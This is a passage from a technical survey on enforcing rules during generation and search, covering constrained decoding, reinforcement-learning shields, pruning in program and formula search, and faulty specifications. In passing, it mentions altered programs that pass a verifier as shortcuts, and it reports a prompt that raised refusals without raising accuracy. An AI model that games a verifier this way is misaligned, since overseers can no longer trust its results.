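Blocking tokens can work well if the checker accepts every valid program. When a model always takes its most probable token, such a checker changes only outputs that would have been invalid. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple configuration file format that a checker can cover completely. Blocking tokens improved performance by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they made the checker reject some valid features, performance fell by as much as 97%.

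Training can also reduce the damage from an incomplete checker. After Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for programs that the TypeScript checker accepts, its constrained score on HumanEval rose by 5.3 points to about 77%, still below its score of about 82% without the checker.

### CRANE and SEVerA on the same problems

In their SEVerA experiments, Banerjee and colleagues also ran CRANE on the 47 word problems from GSM-Symbolic. Both systems let Qwen3-8B reason first, but CRANE blocked tokens inside the formula, while SEVerA's agent checked the finished formula.

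| Method | Correct | Accuracy | Invalid formulas | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 18 | 38.3% | 5 | 10.9 |
| CRANE | 21 | 44.7% | 1 | 18.4 |
| SEVerA, untuned | 25 | 53.2% | 0 | 12.8 |

SEVerA solved four more problems than CRANE, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.5). SEVerA's agent also had extra samples, violation feedback and prompts written for the task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that checking whole outputs gives better answers than blocking tokens.

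Checking the finished output may be faster than constraining each token when most outputs are already valid. Without constraints, the model wrote an invalid formula for only about one problem in ten, so SEVerA rarely had to resample because of an invalid formula. CRANE guarantees only that the text so far could still become a valid formula, so it can return an unfinished formula.

For reasoning tasks, the safest design lets the model reason freely and enforces the rule only on the answer. If the checker rejects some valid outputs, as with TypeScript, a developer can first generate code without constraints, keep it if it compiles, and block tokens only when regenerating code that doesn't. Blocking from the first token makes sense when the checker accepts every valid output and the model would otherwise often get the format wrong.

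### Do the strongest models still show either effect?

Among the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free text, by 1.6 and 4.3 points on average. Lee and colleagues' format had only a field for the reasoning and one for the answer, which may explain why Haiku didn't show the large loss it had in Fan's experiment. When Fan used a similarly short form, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free text.

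A recent model can still fail badly when forced to use a format it handles poorly. With enforced JSON, gpt-5.4-nano did about as well as with free text. With enforced XML, another data format, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of working out the solution. Requesting XML without enforcing it lowered accuracy by less than three points, so token blocking caused most of the drop.

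The strongest model in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 128 of 133 competition problems in free text and 121 with Fan's long form. That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09), and it shrank to 2.3 points when the model could think before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on the hard competition problems with or without the form. But two later reruns with the form gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. The reruns weaken the evidence that the form doesn't lower Sonnet's accuracy.

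The possible benefit also shrinks as models make fewer format errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) enforced a format on tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote every call in a valid format, and their accuracy didn't change. The share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were valid rose from 84.5% to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%, so about a third of the extra valid calls were correct.

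Unfamiliar programming languages may be an exception. Mündler and colleagues cite tests in which 40% to 60% of leading models' OCaml and Haskell programs failed to compile. Those models are well over a year old, and neither team tested type-constrained decoding on a closed frontier model.

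## Forbidding actions in reinforcement learning and games

A single move by a robot or game player can break a rule or end the run. Forbidding such moves often makes a reinforcement learning agent learn faster, and it can raise the final score if the forbidden moves are useless or fatal. But the score will fall if the rule also forbids moves that good solutions need.

### How a shield works

To build a shield, a developer needs a model of the environment and a rule. Suppose a robot starts at `S` in this small grid world and earns a reward for reaching `G`:

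```
          1  2  3  4  5
top       S  .  .  .  G
bottom    .  ~  ~  X  .
```

The robot can move up, down, left or right. `X` is lava and `~` is ice, where the robot slides one tile to the right whatever it does. The rule is $\Box\,\neg\text{lava}$, which means "at every step, not in lava". A program computes the shield by working backwards:

1. It marks the lava tile as lost.
2. It marks any tile where every action leads to a marked tile. This catches the third tile of the bottom row, and then the second.
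3. When it finds no more such tiles, it permits only the actions that lead to an unmarked tile.

The shield therefore stops the robot from stepping onto the ice, although the ice itself is harmless. The robot can still reach `G` along the top row in four moves, and it has to learn that route by trial and error.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a tank that must stay below 100 liters. Once opened, the tank's valve has to stay open for at least three seconds and can let in 2 liters per second. The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because at 94 liters, three seconds of inflow could fill it. Within these limits, the learner looks for the settings that use the least energy.

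If the environment is partly random, the program computes a risk for each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest probability of breaking the rule that any behavior can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky action. With a threshold above zero, some runs can still break the rule.

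### Removing an action or replacing it

A shield can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, which game researchers call masking. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. Masking one raises the probability of each of the others from 25% to 33%. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a reward, the learning algorithm raises that action's score and lowers the scores of the other two permitted actions. The masked action's score doesn't change, so the agent learns nothing about it from this step.

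Alternatively, the shield can let the agent choose freely and replace a forbidden choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways for the learning algorithm to treat the action that the agent proposed. It can penalize the action, which discourages the agent from choosing it again but doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. Or it can credit the action with the reward that the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to stop. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

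Replacement works with any learning algorithm, whereas masking requires one that accepts a list of permitted actions. But Pranger and Könighofer point out that replacement can bias what the agent learns, because the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose.

### Faster learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test and usually learned faster. In the water tank, both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

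Blocking doesn't explain all of the faster learning in the grid worlds. When the shield replaced an action, the agent learned about both the proposed action and the executed one, and in one version about up to four actions in a single step. Violations also carried a penalty, so avoiding them raised the reward even if the agent got no better at the task.

Huang and Ontañón provide clearer evidence. They trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, where an order is invalid if it goes to an empty tile or to a unit the player doesn't control. Some agents had a mask that hid invalid units, and others were penalized for invalid orders. The table gives average rewards after 500,000 training steps, using the best of four penalty sizes on each map. A score of 40 counts as solving the task.

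| Map size | Chance that a random unit choice is valid | Penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a well-chosen penalty worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, most penalized agents learned to avoid invalid orders but gathered almost nothing. They seldom found a valid order that earned a reward, so they learned mainly from penalties. Agents trained with neither a mask nor a penalty also failed on the larger maps. Their reward didn't subtract anything for invalid orders, so the mask's advantage isn't an effect of the scoring. Invalid orders achieve nothing in this game, so the mask can't have removed a good strategy.

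Pranger and Könighofer's recent experiments gave similar results. In one of their grid worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent learned this quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. In the other, where the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

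A shield can also compensate for a lack of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Shielded agents did better than unshielded ones with small datasets, and about equally well with large ones. We would expect this if the shield mainly gives an agent knowledge it could otherwise learn from more data.

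### The effect on the final reward

Several recent theorems bound how much reward an agent can lose by using a shield. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy a shield permits earns nearly as much as the best safe policy, and that the gap shrinks as the estimate of risk improves. *ProSh* (2025) proves that shielded policies can match the best safe policy if the shield allows a little extra risk, with the amount depending on the error in its estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as nearly optimal if, for every policy that obeys the rule, the shield permits one that earns almost as much.

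All three results compare the shielded agent only with other safe agents, so it could still earn less than an agent that breaks the rule. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 1 point for falling into lava and loses 0.01 for each move. A short route takes 4 moves and has a 2% risk of lava, while a detour takes 14 moves and has none. The expected reward is about 0.92 for the short route and 0.86 for the detour. A shield with a risk threshold of 1% forbids the short route and so lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.06. If the robot loses 10 points for falling into lava instead, the short route's expected reward drops to 0.74, and the shield forbids a route the robot should avoid anyway.

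Real shields can also be more cautious than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares three shielded learners with two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that limit violations during training but don't block actions. The table shows the average reward, with the probability of staying safe in brackets:

| Task | Three shielded learners | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
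|---|---|---|---|
| cartpole | 200, 200, 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| cartpole2 | 31, 43, 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| mountain_car | 91, 85, 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |

On cartpole2, even the best shielded learner received less than half as much reward as CPO. The new shield guarantees a 98% chance of staying safe on this task, and CPO reached 98% without a shield. Most of the reward loss therefore came from gaining the last two percentage points of safety. On mountain_car, the shielded learners were the safest and received the most reward.

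### Agents that depend on the shield

An agent trained with a shield may never learn to follow the rule by itself. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask that had blocked invalid actions during training, the agent's reward on the largest map fell from 40.0 to 17.4. It tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. It still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, so it had learned the task, but it relied on the mask to rule out invalid actions.

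In the most extreme case, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the recovery-based shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for the whole run and earned the full survival bonus of 1,000 points. A high score under a shield can therefore be poor evidence of what the agent has learned.

A shield can also be added after training. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adjusts a trained policy while it runs. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the adjusted policy's discounted reward, which counts early rewards more than later ones, stays close to that of the original policy. An agent that trains without the shield can't become dependent on it during training.

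### Broken edits and illegal moves

Language-model agents are usually already trained, so blocking actions can't speed up their learning in the same way, but it can still keep a mistake from ruining a run. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a coding agent an edit command that discards any change that introduces a major error, such as broken syntax. The agent sees the error and the affected code, then tries again. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent fixed 54 of 300 software bugs (18.0%) with this check, 45 (15.0%) without it, and 31 (10.3%) without the edit command at all.

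The difference of nine bugs could be chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.4), and the check combines blocking with an error message. But the check addresses a common problem. In the full set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit, and after one failure the chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. A file with broken syntax can't be part of a working fix, although an agent might temporarily break the syntax while making a change in several steps.

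Later coding agents have other checks of this kind. *SWE-Edit* (2026) calls editing by exact text replacement current best practice. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) refuses an edit if the text to replace appears more than once, and can't submit its work until it has run the available tests on the latest version.

Models also break the simpler rules of board games and puzzles. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoHarness* that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the same model write a program that checks whether a move is legal, and revise it using errors from practice games. During play, if the program rejects a move as illegal, the model gets a warning and tries again.

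With its checker, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.3% of matches across 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. In 16 single-player games, its average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. The published scores for each game reproduce these averages. Grouping the single-player games by how often Flash made legal moves without the checker shows where the gain came from:

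| Legal moves without the checker | Games | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95% | 5 | +0.19 |
| 95% to just under 100% | 5 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 6 | +0.04 |

Most of the gain came from the games where illegal moves were common, and two of them, PegJump and RushHour, account for two thirds of it. In the last row there were no illegal moves to block, so the small gain there is probably due to chance.

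Lou and colleagues' claim that the checker prevents all illegal moves in 145 games was true in their tests of the generated code, but not in actual play. Flash still made illegal moves in 7 of the 16 single-player games, up to 3.4% of its moves in one of them. Flash with the checker also beat the larger Pro without one, but Pro made illegal moves too, so it might again have outperformed Flash if both had a checker.

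The researchers also removed the list of legal moves from some of the games' prompts, so giving the models that list might have produced part of the gain. Stronger models have less to gain from either a list of legal moves or a ban on illegal ones. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made illegal moves in only 2 of the 16 single-player games.

### Rules written from recorded failures

A game's rules are fixed, but an agent in a less formal environment may have to discover which actions to forbid. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write rules forbidding actions, based on recorded runs. One task in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, requires the agent to focus on a thermometer before the substance it is testing. The wrong order can end the run immediately. The model writes this requirement as a rule by filling in one of six templates,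 and a fixed program turns the rule into a checker.

MetaAct then replays the recorded runs to see what the rule would have blocked. It keeps the rule only if the rule passes three tests:

- It blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful runs.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that changed something, counting successful runs and failed runs that made enough progress.

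A rejected rule goes back to the model with examples of its mistakes, for up to three rounds.

With these rules, the share of the agent's ScienceWorld runs with a violation was 0%, down from 70% without them, and its average score rose from 44.5 to 54.6 out of 100. In WebShop, a simulated online store, violations fell from 40% to 1% and the score rose by 8.0 points. The number of WebShop tasks the agent fully completed rose less, from about 22 to 27 out of 100, and that increase could be due to chance.

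The ScienceWorld gain makes sense because the forbidden action tended to end the run, so blocking it gave the agent time to finish the experiment. Unconstrained runs often ended within a step or two of the mistake and averaged 11 actions, compared with 31 for runs under the rules.

MetaAct also helps separate the effect of forbidding an action from the effect of telling the agent the rule. Putting the same rules in the prompt left violations at 70% and the score almost unchanged. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, a message at the moment of the violation raised the score by 5.7 points, and adding a block raised the total gain to 8.6. The message alone therefore provided most of the gain, but only the block eliminated violations. Even when shown the exact rule and given two retries, the ScienceWorld agent corrected its action only 35% of the time.

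The main results probably overstate the effect. They show MetaAct succeeding on 22 of 60 ScienceWorld tasks, against 16 for the best competitor, with a score of 62.1, but in the ablation its score averaged 50.8 over three runs. MetaAct also did well on two other benchmarks, but constraints can't explain those results because it wrote no rules for ALFWorld and apparently none for TextCraft.

### Whether good solutions need the forbidden action

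Zhao and colleagues also tested two guards that don't check their rules against recorded runs. AgentSpec used rules written by a language model, and OntoGuard used rules derived from demonstrations. The table shows the number of tasks completed, with a standard unguarded agent, ReAct, for comparison:

| Agent | ALFWorld (134) | ScienceWorld (60) | TextCraft (60) | WebShop (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
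| ReAct, no guard | 114 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| AgentSpec | 45 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| OntoGuard | 40 | 4 | 47 | 4 |

Both guards cut success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, by more than half, and AgentSpec's agent completed no tasks on WebShop. The guards probably blocked actions the tasks required, though a competitor set up the tests and may not have shown either system at its best. Rules written by people aren't always better. On TextCraft, a crafting game, MetaAct completed 57 tasks, while a version with the researchers' handwritten rules completed 37.

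An early version of MetaAct produced such a rule. The model was given only failed WebShop runs, and its rule would have blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. Agents take many of the same actions whether they succeed or fail, so an action that is common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause the failures. The pruning condition for whole programs also applies to actions, so a rule helps only if it interferes with bad runs more than with good ones.

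The replay test measures this directly, but it can overstate the harm if a successful run contains a forbidden action that the agent could easily have replaced. It can also understate the harm if the agent rarely succeeds, because there are few good runs to check against. On ScienceWorld, successful runs were so scarce that dropping the limit on blocking them had no effect. Dropping the limit on blocking actions that changed something, however, raised the share of accepted rules that proved harmful from 19% to 32%.

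## Ruling out candidates in program and formula search

Many program searches change an earlier candidate and keep the change if the result is better. Such a search may have to pass through invalid candidates, which break the rule, to reach a good valid one. Discarding invalid candidates early can save a great deal of time if the search can reach good valid ones without passing through them. If it can't, a search that keeps some invalid candidates can do better. For formula fitting, one group reports lower error under constraints and another reports higher error.

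### A gap between two valid regions

Suppose nine candidates lie in a row. A search starts at position 1, moves one position at a time, and accepts a move only if the score doesn't fall.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rule | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

A search that discards invalid candidates stops at position 3, with a score of 4. A search that keeps them crosses the gap to position 8, which has the highest score and obeys the rule.

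If the three scores in the gap are instead 10, 12 and 10, the search that keeps invalid candidates climbs to position 5 and stays there, where the candidate is unusable. The search that excludes invalid candidates still ends at position 3. High-scoring invalid candidates are shortcuts, like the altered Dafny programs that verify, and excluding them keeps the search from ending on one.

How the search moves also affects whether the gap matters. A search that could move four positions at once could jump from 3 to 7 without passing through an invalid candidate. A language model that writes a completely new program may land anywhere in the search space.

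A common compromise is to keep invalid candidates but subtract a penalty from their scores. With the scores in the table, a penalty of 1 or less lets the search cross the gap, and a larger one stops it at position 3. If the scores in the gap are 10, 12 and 10 instead, no fixed penalty works, because a penalty of 6 or less traps the search at position 5 and a larger one keeps it from entering the gap. Zhou and He, in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, show that a suitable penalty can lead to the same choices as always preferring the valid candidate, or as comparing the scores alone.

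Another method keeps two populations, one of valid candidates ranked by score and one of invalid candidates ranked by how little they break the rule. Changing a member of one population can produce a member of the other. In the example, the invalid population would drift toward the edges of the gap, and some of its descendants could be at position 7.

Research on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidates and select among them, gives some support for keeping invalid ones. The survey *Use of Infeasible Solutions During Constrained Evolutionary Search* (2016) notes that older methods preferred valid candidates and that later studies found shortcomings in this. In *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (2013), While and Hingston conclude that keeping invalid candidates matters mainly for its effect on the chance of finding the best solution, rather than on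 the running time. The search stuck at position 3 is an example, since more time wouldn't help it. While and Hingston also got better results than earlier single-score methods by treating constraints and scores as separate objectives.

A search can also repair invalid candidates. He, Zhou and Yao, in *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, studied the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Repairing overweight selections was more efficient than penalizing them. SEVerA's fallback for numbers is also a repair, since it moves a rejected number to the nearest permitted value.

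### Two searches for faster machine code

Two systems that speed up machine code, the instructions a processor runs, treat incorrect programs in opposite ways. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, let their system, STOKE, pass through incorrect programs. It runs each candidate on test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original program's output. The cost of a candidate is

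$$\text{cost} = \text{wrong bits} + \text{estimated running time}$$

with an extra charge for crashes and similar errors. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by $d$, STOKE accepts it with probability $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed number, so the search can get worse for a while before it gets better.

A verifier that returns only "equal" or "not equal" does not distinguish a program with one wrong bit from a useless one. Counting the wrong bits gives the search what Schkufza and colleagues call a notion of "almost correct". It is also much faster than their verifier, which could check fewer than 100 candidates per second, so STOKE uses the verifier only on the most promising programs.

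One test was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The standard compiler gcc split one large multiplication into four smaller ones. STOKE found a version that does the large multiplication in a single instruction, is 16 lines shorter and runs 1.6 times as fast. The verifier proved that this version matches the original. According to Schkufza and colleagues, no series of short improvements leads from gcc's version to STOKE's. A search limited to small, correct changes would probably have missed STOKE's version, although Schkufza and colleagues didn't run one for comparison.

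*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues) confined its search to correct programs and still found very fast ones. It starts from several random but correct versions of a cryptographic routine. It changes one, times both versions on the actual processor, and keeps the new one if it is at least as fast. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one. It can also move an operation earlier or later, but never before its inputs are ready or after another operation that uses its result.

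In one example, small changes of this kind shorten a program from 18 instructions to 12. The program adds large numbers in several parts, and the processor stores the carry from each addition in a single place. An unrelated addition would overwrite the carry, so the original program first copies it elsewhere and later adds it back. CryptOpt makes the copying unnecessary by moving the addition that needs the carry directly after the one that produces it. It also replaces one instruction.

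CryptOpt can use such moves to get from any valid order of operations to any other. It may still have to go through slower programs to reach a fast one, so it starts several searches and continues the most promising one.

CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as GCC's and 1.19 times as fast as that of Clang, another compiler, across nine versions of the arithmetic and eight processors. It also set speed records on a new Intel processor for the arithmetic behind two widely used cryptographic systems. In a separate test, it ran on average 5% faster than hand-written code for Bitcoin, but the checker lacked the features to verify CryptOpt's code in that test.

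The checker has been proved correct, and it examines only the best program, at the end of the search. Kuepper and colleagues designed it together with the search so that it would accept every valid program the search could produce. For example, the search may change the order in which a program adds three numbers, and the checker treats the two versions as equivalent because the order doesn't affect the sum. A less capable checker might have rejected the fastest programs.

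In normal use, every program CryptOpt generates passes the checker, so the checker prunes nothing but does protect against bugs in the search. The search's moves exclude incorrect programs, but we can't tell how much this contributed to the speed of the generated code, because the compilers used for comparison, GCC and Clang, are also supposed to produce correct code. Measuring the contribution would require comparing CryptOpt with a version whose search may pass through incorrect programs.

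### Rejecting unfinished programs

Some searches build programs piece by piece and can reject a program before it is complete. *Component-Based Synthesis of Table Consolidation and Transformation Tasks from Examples* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) introduces Morpheus, which writes programs that rearrange tables of data. The user supplies an input table and the desired output table.

Suppose the input lists three students in four columns, and the desired output keeps all four columns but only two students. Morpheus generates an unfinished program that selects columns but doesn't yet specify which ones. Selecting columns never changes the number of rows, so the result would still list three students. A solver detects this conflict, and Morpheus rejects the program without trying any of the 15 possible selections.

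The descriptions of the operations can be incomplete as long as they are true. A program that produces the right table is consistent with all of them, so this deduction never rejects a correct program. Morpheus also never rejects an unfinished program that could be completed into a correct one.

Feng and colleagues tested Morpheus on 80 tasks from an online programming forum, with a limit of five minutes per task. Without deduction, it solved 54 tasks, with a median time of 95.5 seconds. With deduction based on descriptions that covered only the numbers of rows and columns, it solved 68 tasks, with a median of 8.6 seconds. With more precise descriptions, it solved 78, with a median of 3.6 seconds. Deduction took only about 15% of the running time.

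Morpheus also uses a simple statistical model of existing code to decide which programs to try first. Feng and colleagues tested all four combinations of this guide and deduction:

| Tasks solved (of 80) | No statistical guide | Statistical guide |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 23 | 54 |
| Deduction | 61 | 78 |

Adding deduction let the search solve 38 more tasks without the guide and 24 more with it. This is strong evidence that pruning helps even when a guide already steers the search. But the pruned programs would have failed the user's example anyway, so the experiment shows the value of detecting failures early. A safety rule, by contrast, may exclude programs that would have completed the task.

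### Formulas with known bounds

In SEVerA's formula-fitting example, the verifier had to judge a whole family of formulas at once, because SEVerA chooses the parameters only after the proof. The power law that passed, $ax^d$, had $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. The proof has two cases:

- When $x$ is at most 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result. Since $d \le 0.8$, we have $x^d \ge x^{0.8}$.
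- When $x$ is at least 1, a larger exponent gives a larger result. Since $d \ge 0.5$, we have $x^d \ge \sqrt{x}$.

Multiplying by $a$, which is at least 1, can't make the result smaller, so every formula in the family obeys both bounds.

This test can reject a family that contains the right answer. If the planner had allowed $d$ to range from 0 to 1, the family would still have included the hidden formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$. But the member with $a=1$ and $d=0.9$ gives 0.54 at $x=0.5$, where the rule requires at least 0.57, so the verifier would have rejected the draft and the planner would have had to narrow the range.

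Once a family passes, tuning stays within the valid region and never has to cross an invalid one. The planner can switch to a different family by writing a new draft.

Banerjee and colleagues ran the 35 formula-fitting tasks at two noise levels, with 600 training points each, and SEVerA produced a verified formula for 33. They compared SEVerA with PySR, which evolves formulas through random changes, and LLM-SR, in which a language model writes formulas with adjustable parameters. The error below is the average squared error, scaled by the size of the data:

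| Rival and noise level | Tasks where the rival broke no rule | Rival's error | SEVerA's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, 5% | 13 | 0.3113 | 0.0593 |
| PySR, 10% | 13 | 0.1217 | 0.0879 |
| LLM-SR, 5% | 24 | 0.1580 | 0.0200 |
| LLM-SR, 10% | 23 | 0.1583 | 0.0205 |

SEVerA's error was lower in every row, but Banerjee and colleagues averaged only over tasks where the rival's formula obeyed the rule on the test data. For PySR, this excludes 22 of the 35 tasks. A task is excluded even if the formula fits well and falls only slightly below a bound at one test point. We therefore don't know how the systems compare in accuracy across all the tasks.

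The averages may also depend on a few bad fits. PySR's error fell by more than half when the noise doubled, which is hard to explain otherwise. Banerjee and colleagues give no results on these tasks for SEVerA without constraints, so its lead could come from a better planner or from the information in the bounds.

### Do true constraints make formulas more accurate?

In principle, enforcing a true bound never has to reduce accuracy. Suppose a formula predicts 1.9 at $x=4$, where the hidden formula gives 2.22 and the rule requires at least 2. Raising the prediction to 2 reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.22. More generally, if $g$ is any fitted formula and $L$ is a true lower bound, then $\max(g, L)$ obeys the bound and is never further from the truth than $g$ at any point. With noisy data, the bound can correct some of the errors caused by noise.

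Banerjee and colleagues write that constraints help prevent a formula from fitting the noise, and cite *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021). But that paper reports higher training and test errors with constraints. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues had expected constraints to improve accuracy, and write that the results contradict this hypothesis.

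They used 19 known formulas, each with and without noise, and four sets of real measurements. The constraints limited a formula's values or required it to rise or fall with a particular input. For example, the friction of a plate should fall as pressure and temperature rise. Two of their searches used genetic programming, which combines parts of earlier formulas and makes random changes. Both gave invalid formulas the worst possible score, effectively discarding them. A third search kept invalid formulas in a separate population.

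With constraints, the two genetic programming searches did worse on 27 and 32 of the 42 problems, and the two-population search did worse on 19. The published median test errors for the known formulas also show what noise changes:

| Search | No noise: constraints better / worse / equal | Noise: constraints better / worse / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | 2 / 11 / 6 | 6 / 13 / 0 |
| Genetic programming with parameter tuning | 0 / 14 / 5 | 5 / 14 / 0 |
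| Two populations | 3 / 8 / 8 | 11 / 7 / 1 |

In all three searches, constraints helped more often on noisy data than on noise-free data, as expected from the argument about true bounds. Only the two-population search, which kept invalid formulas, did better with constraints more often than it did worse, and only on noisy data. That difference, 11 better against 7 worse, could easily be chance. This search also builds its formulas differently from the other two, so its better results may not come from keeping invalid formulas.

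The hidden formulas obeyed all the constraints, so the loss on these problems must come from how the searches handled the constraints. Kronberger and colleagues suggest that it came from slower progress, less variety among the candidates, and a checker that rejected valid formulas. Their checker calculates the range of each part of a formula separately. For $x$ between 1 and 3, $x^2$ lies between 1 and 9, so the checker calculates the lower bound of $x^2-x$ as $1-3=-2$. The true minimum is 0, but the checker would reject the formula under a rule against negative values.

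Parameter tuning may have added to the problem. It minimized the error without regard to the constraints, so it could turn a valid formula into an invalid one, which the search then discarded. SEVerA avoids this by giving each parameter a permitted range.

Another method fits a polynomial, a sum of powers of the inputs, by calculating the best coefficients that satisfy the constraints instead of searching step by step. It had better test results than all three constrained searches, although some of its formulas had more than a thousand terms. This supports the idea that the searches caused much of the loss, but Kronberger and colleagues didn't test the same polynomials without constraints.

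The constraints had a clearer benefit outside the range of the data. Without them, many friction formulas gave extreme predictions at temperatures near zero. The constrained formulas gave more plausible predictions there, although a few fitted the data badly or predicted the same value everywhere. The test error didn't reflect this benefit because the training and test points for friction came from the same range.

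A follow-up, *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021), kept invalid formulas in the search and minimized constraint violations and training error as separate objectives. All its algorithms still found formulas that obeyed every constraint, and the constraints again improved predictions outside the range of the data.

SEVerA may have done better than Kronberger and colleagues' genetic programming searches because its planner read the bounds before writing a formula. The searches changed formulas at random and used the constraints only to reject the results.

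## When the rule itself is wrong, too weak or too strict

A checker enforces whatever formula the developer gives it, even if the formula doesn't match what the developer wanted. All the results so far therefore depend on the quality of the rules. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, show how a specification can go wrong with a simple task. The program has to find the first position of a number `k` in a sorted array, or return −1 if `k` isn't there. Each of their four faulty specifications contains one mistake:

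| Mistake | Effect on the program |
|---|---|
| The input condition excludes arrays with repeated numbers | Too weak: the program can do anything with those arrays |
| The input condition allows unsorted arrays | Too strict: the verifier rejects a correct binary search, which relies on sorting |
| The output condition accepts any position of `k` | Too weak: the program can return the second or third position |
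| The output condition doesn't allow −1 | Too strict: no program can obey it when `k` is missing |

The first mistake, a narrow input condition, makes the rule weaker, though it may look too strict. A program has to meet the output condition only on inputs that satisfy the input condition, so narrowing the input condition leaves fewer inputs on which it must do so. The first three mistakes can go unnoticed, but the last would be easy to notice in SEVerA, because the planner couldn't write a fallback that always obeys the rule.

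### Rules that are too weak

AgentLTL has a rule against answering from memory. It requires every name, file path and number in the agent's answer to appear in the output of some tool:

$$\forall e \in \text{ent}(a):\quad e \in \text{out}(\tau)$$

Here $\text{ent}(a)$ is the set of names, paths and numbers in the answer $a$, and $\text{out}(\tau)$ is the set of those that appear in the tool outputs of the run $\tau$. If the agent answers "I couldn't find this function", $\text{ent}(a)$ is empty. The rule then has nothing to check, so the answer satisfies it vacuously.

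Elkoussy and Perez measured how often three models followed this rule when locating functions and classes in 16 Python projects. They compared an ordinary prompt with a stricter one that told the model to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. The stricter prompt raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that obeyed the rule from 1.6% to 13.1%, mostly through refusals, while its share of correct answers went from 48.8% to 48.1%. Only 3.4% of its answers were both correct and supported by tool output.

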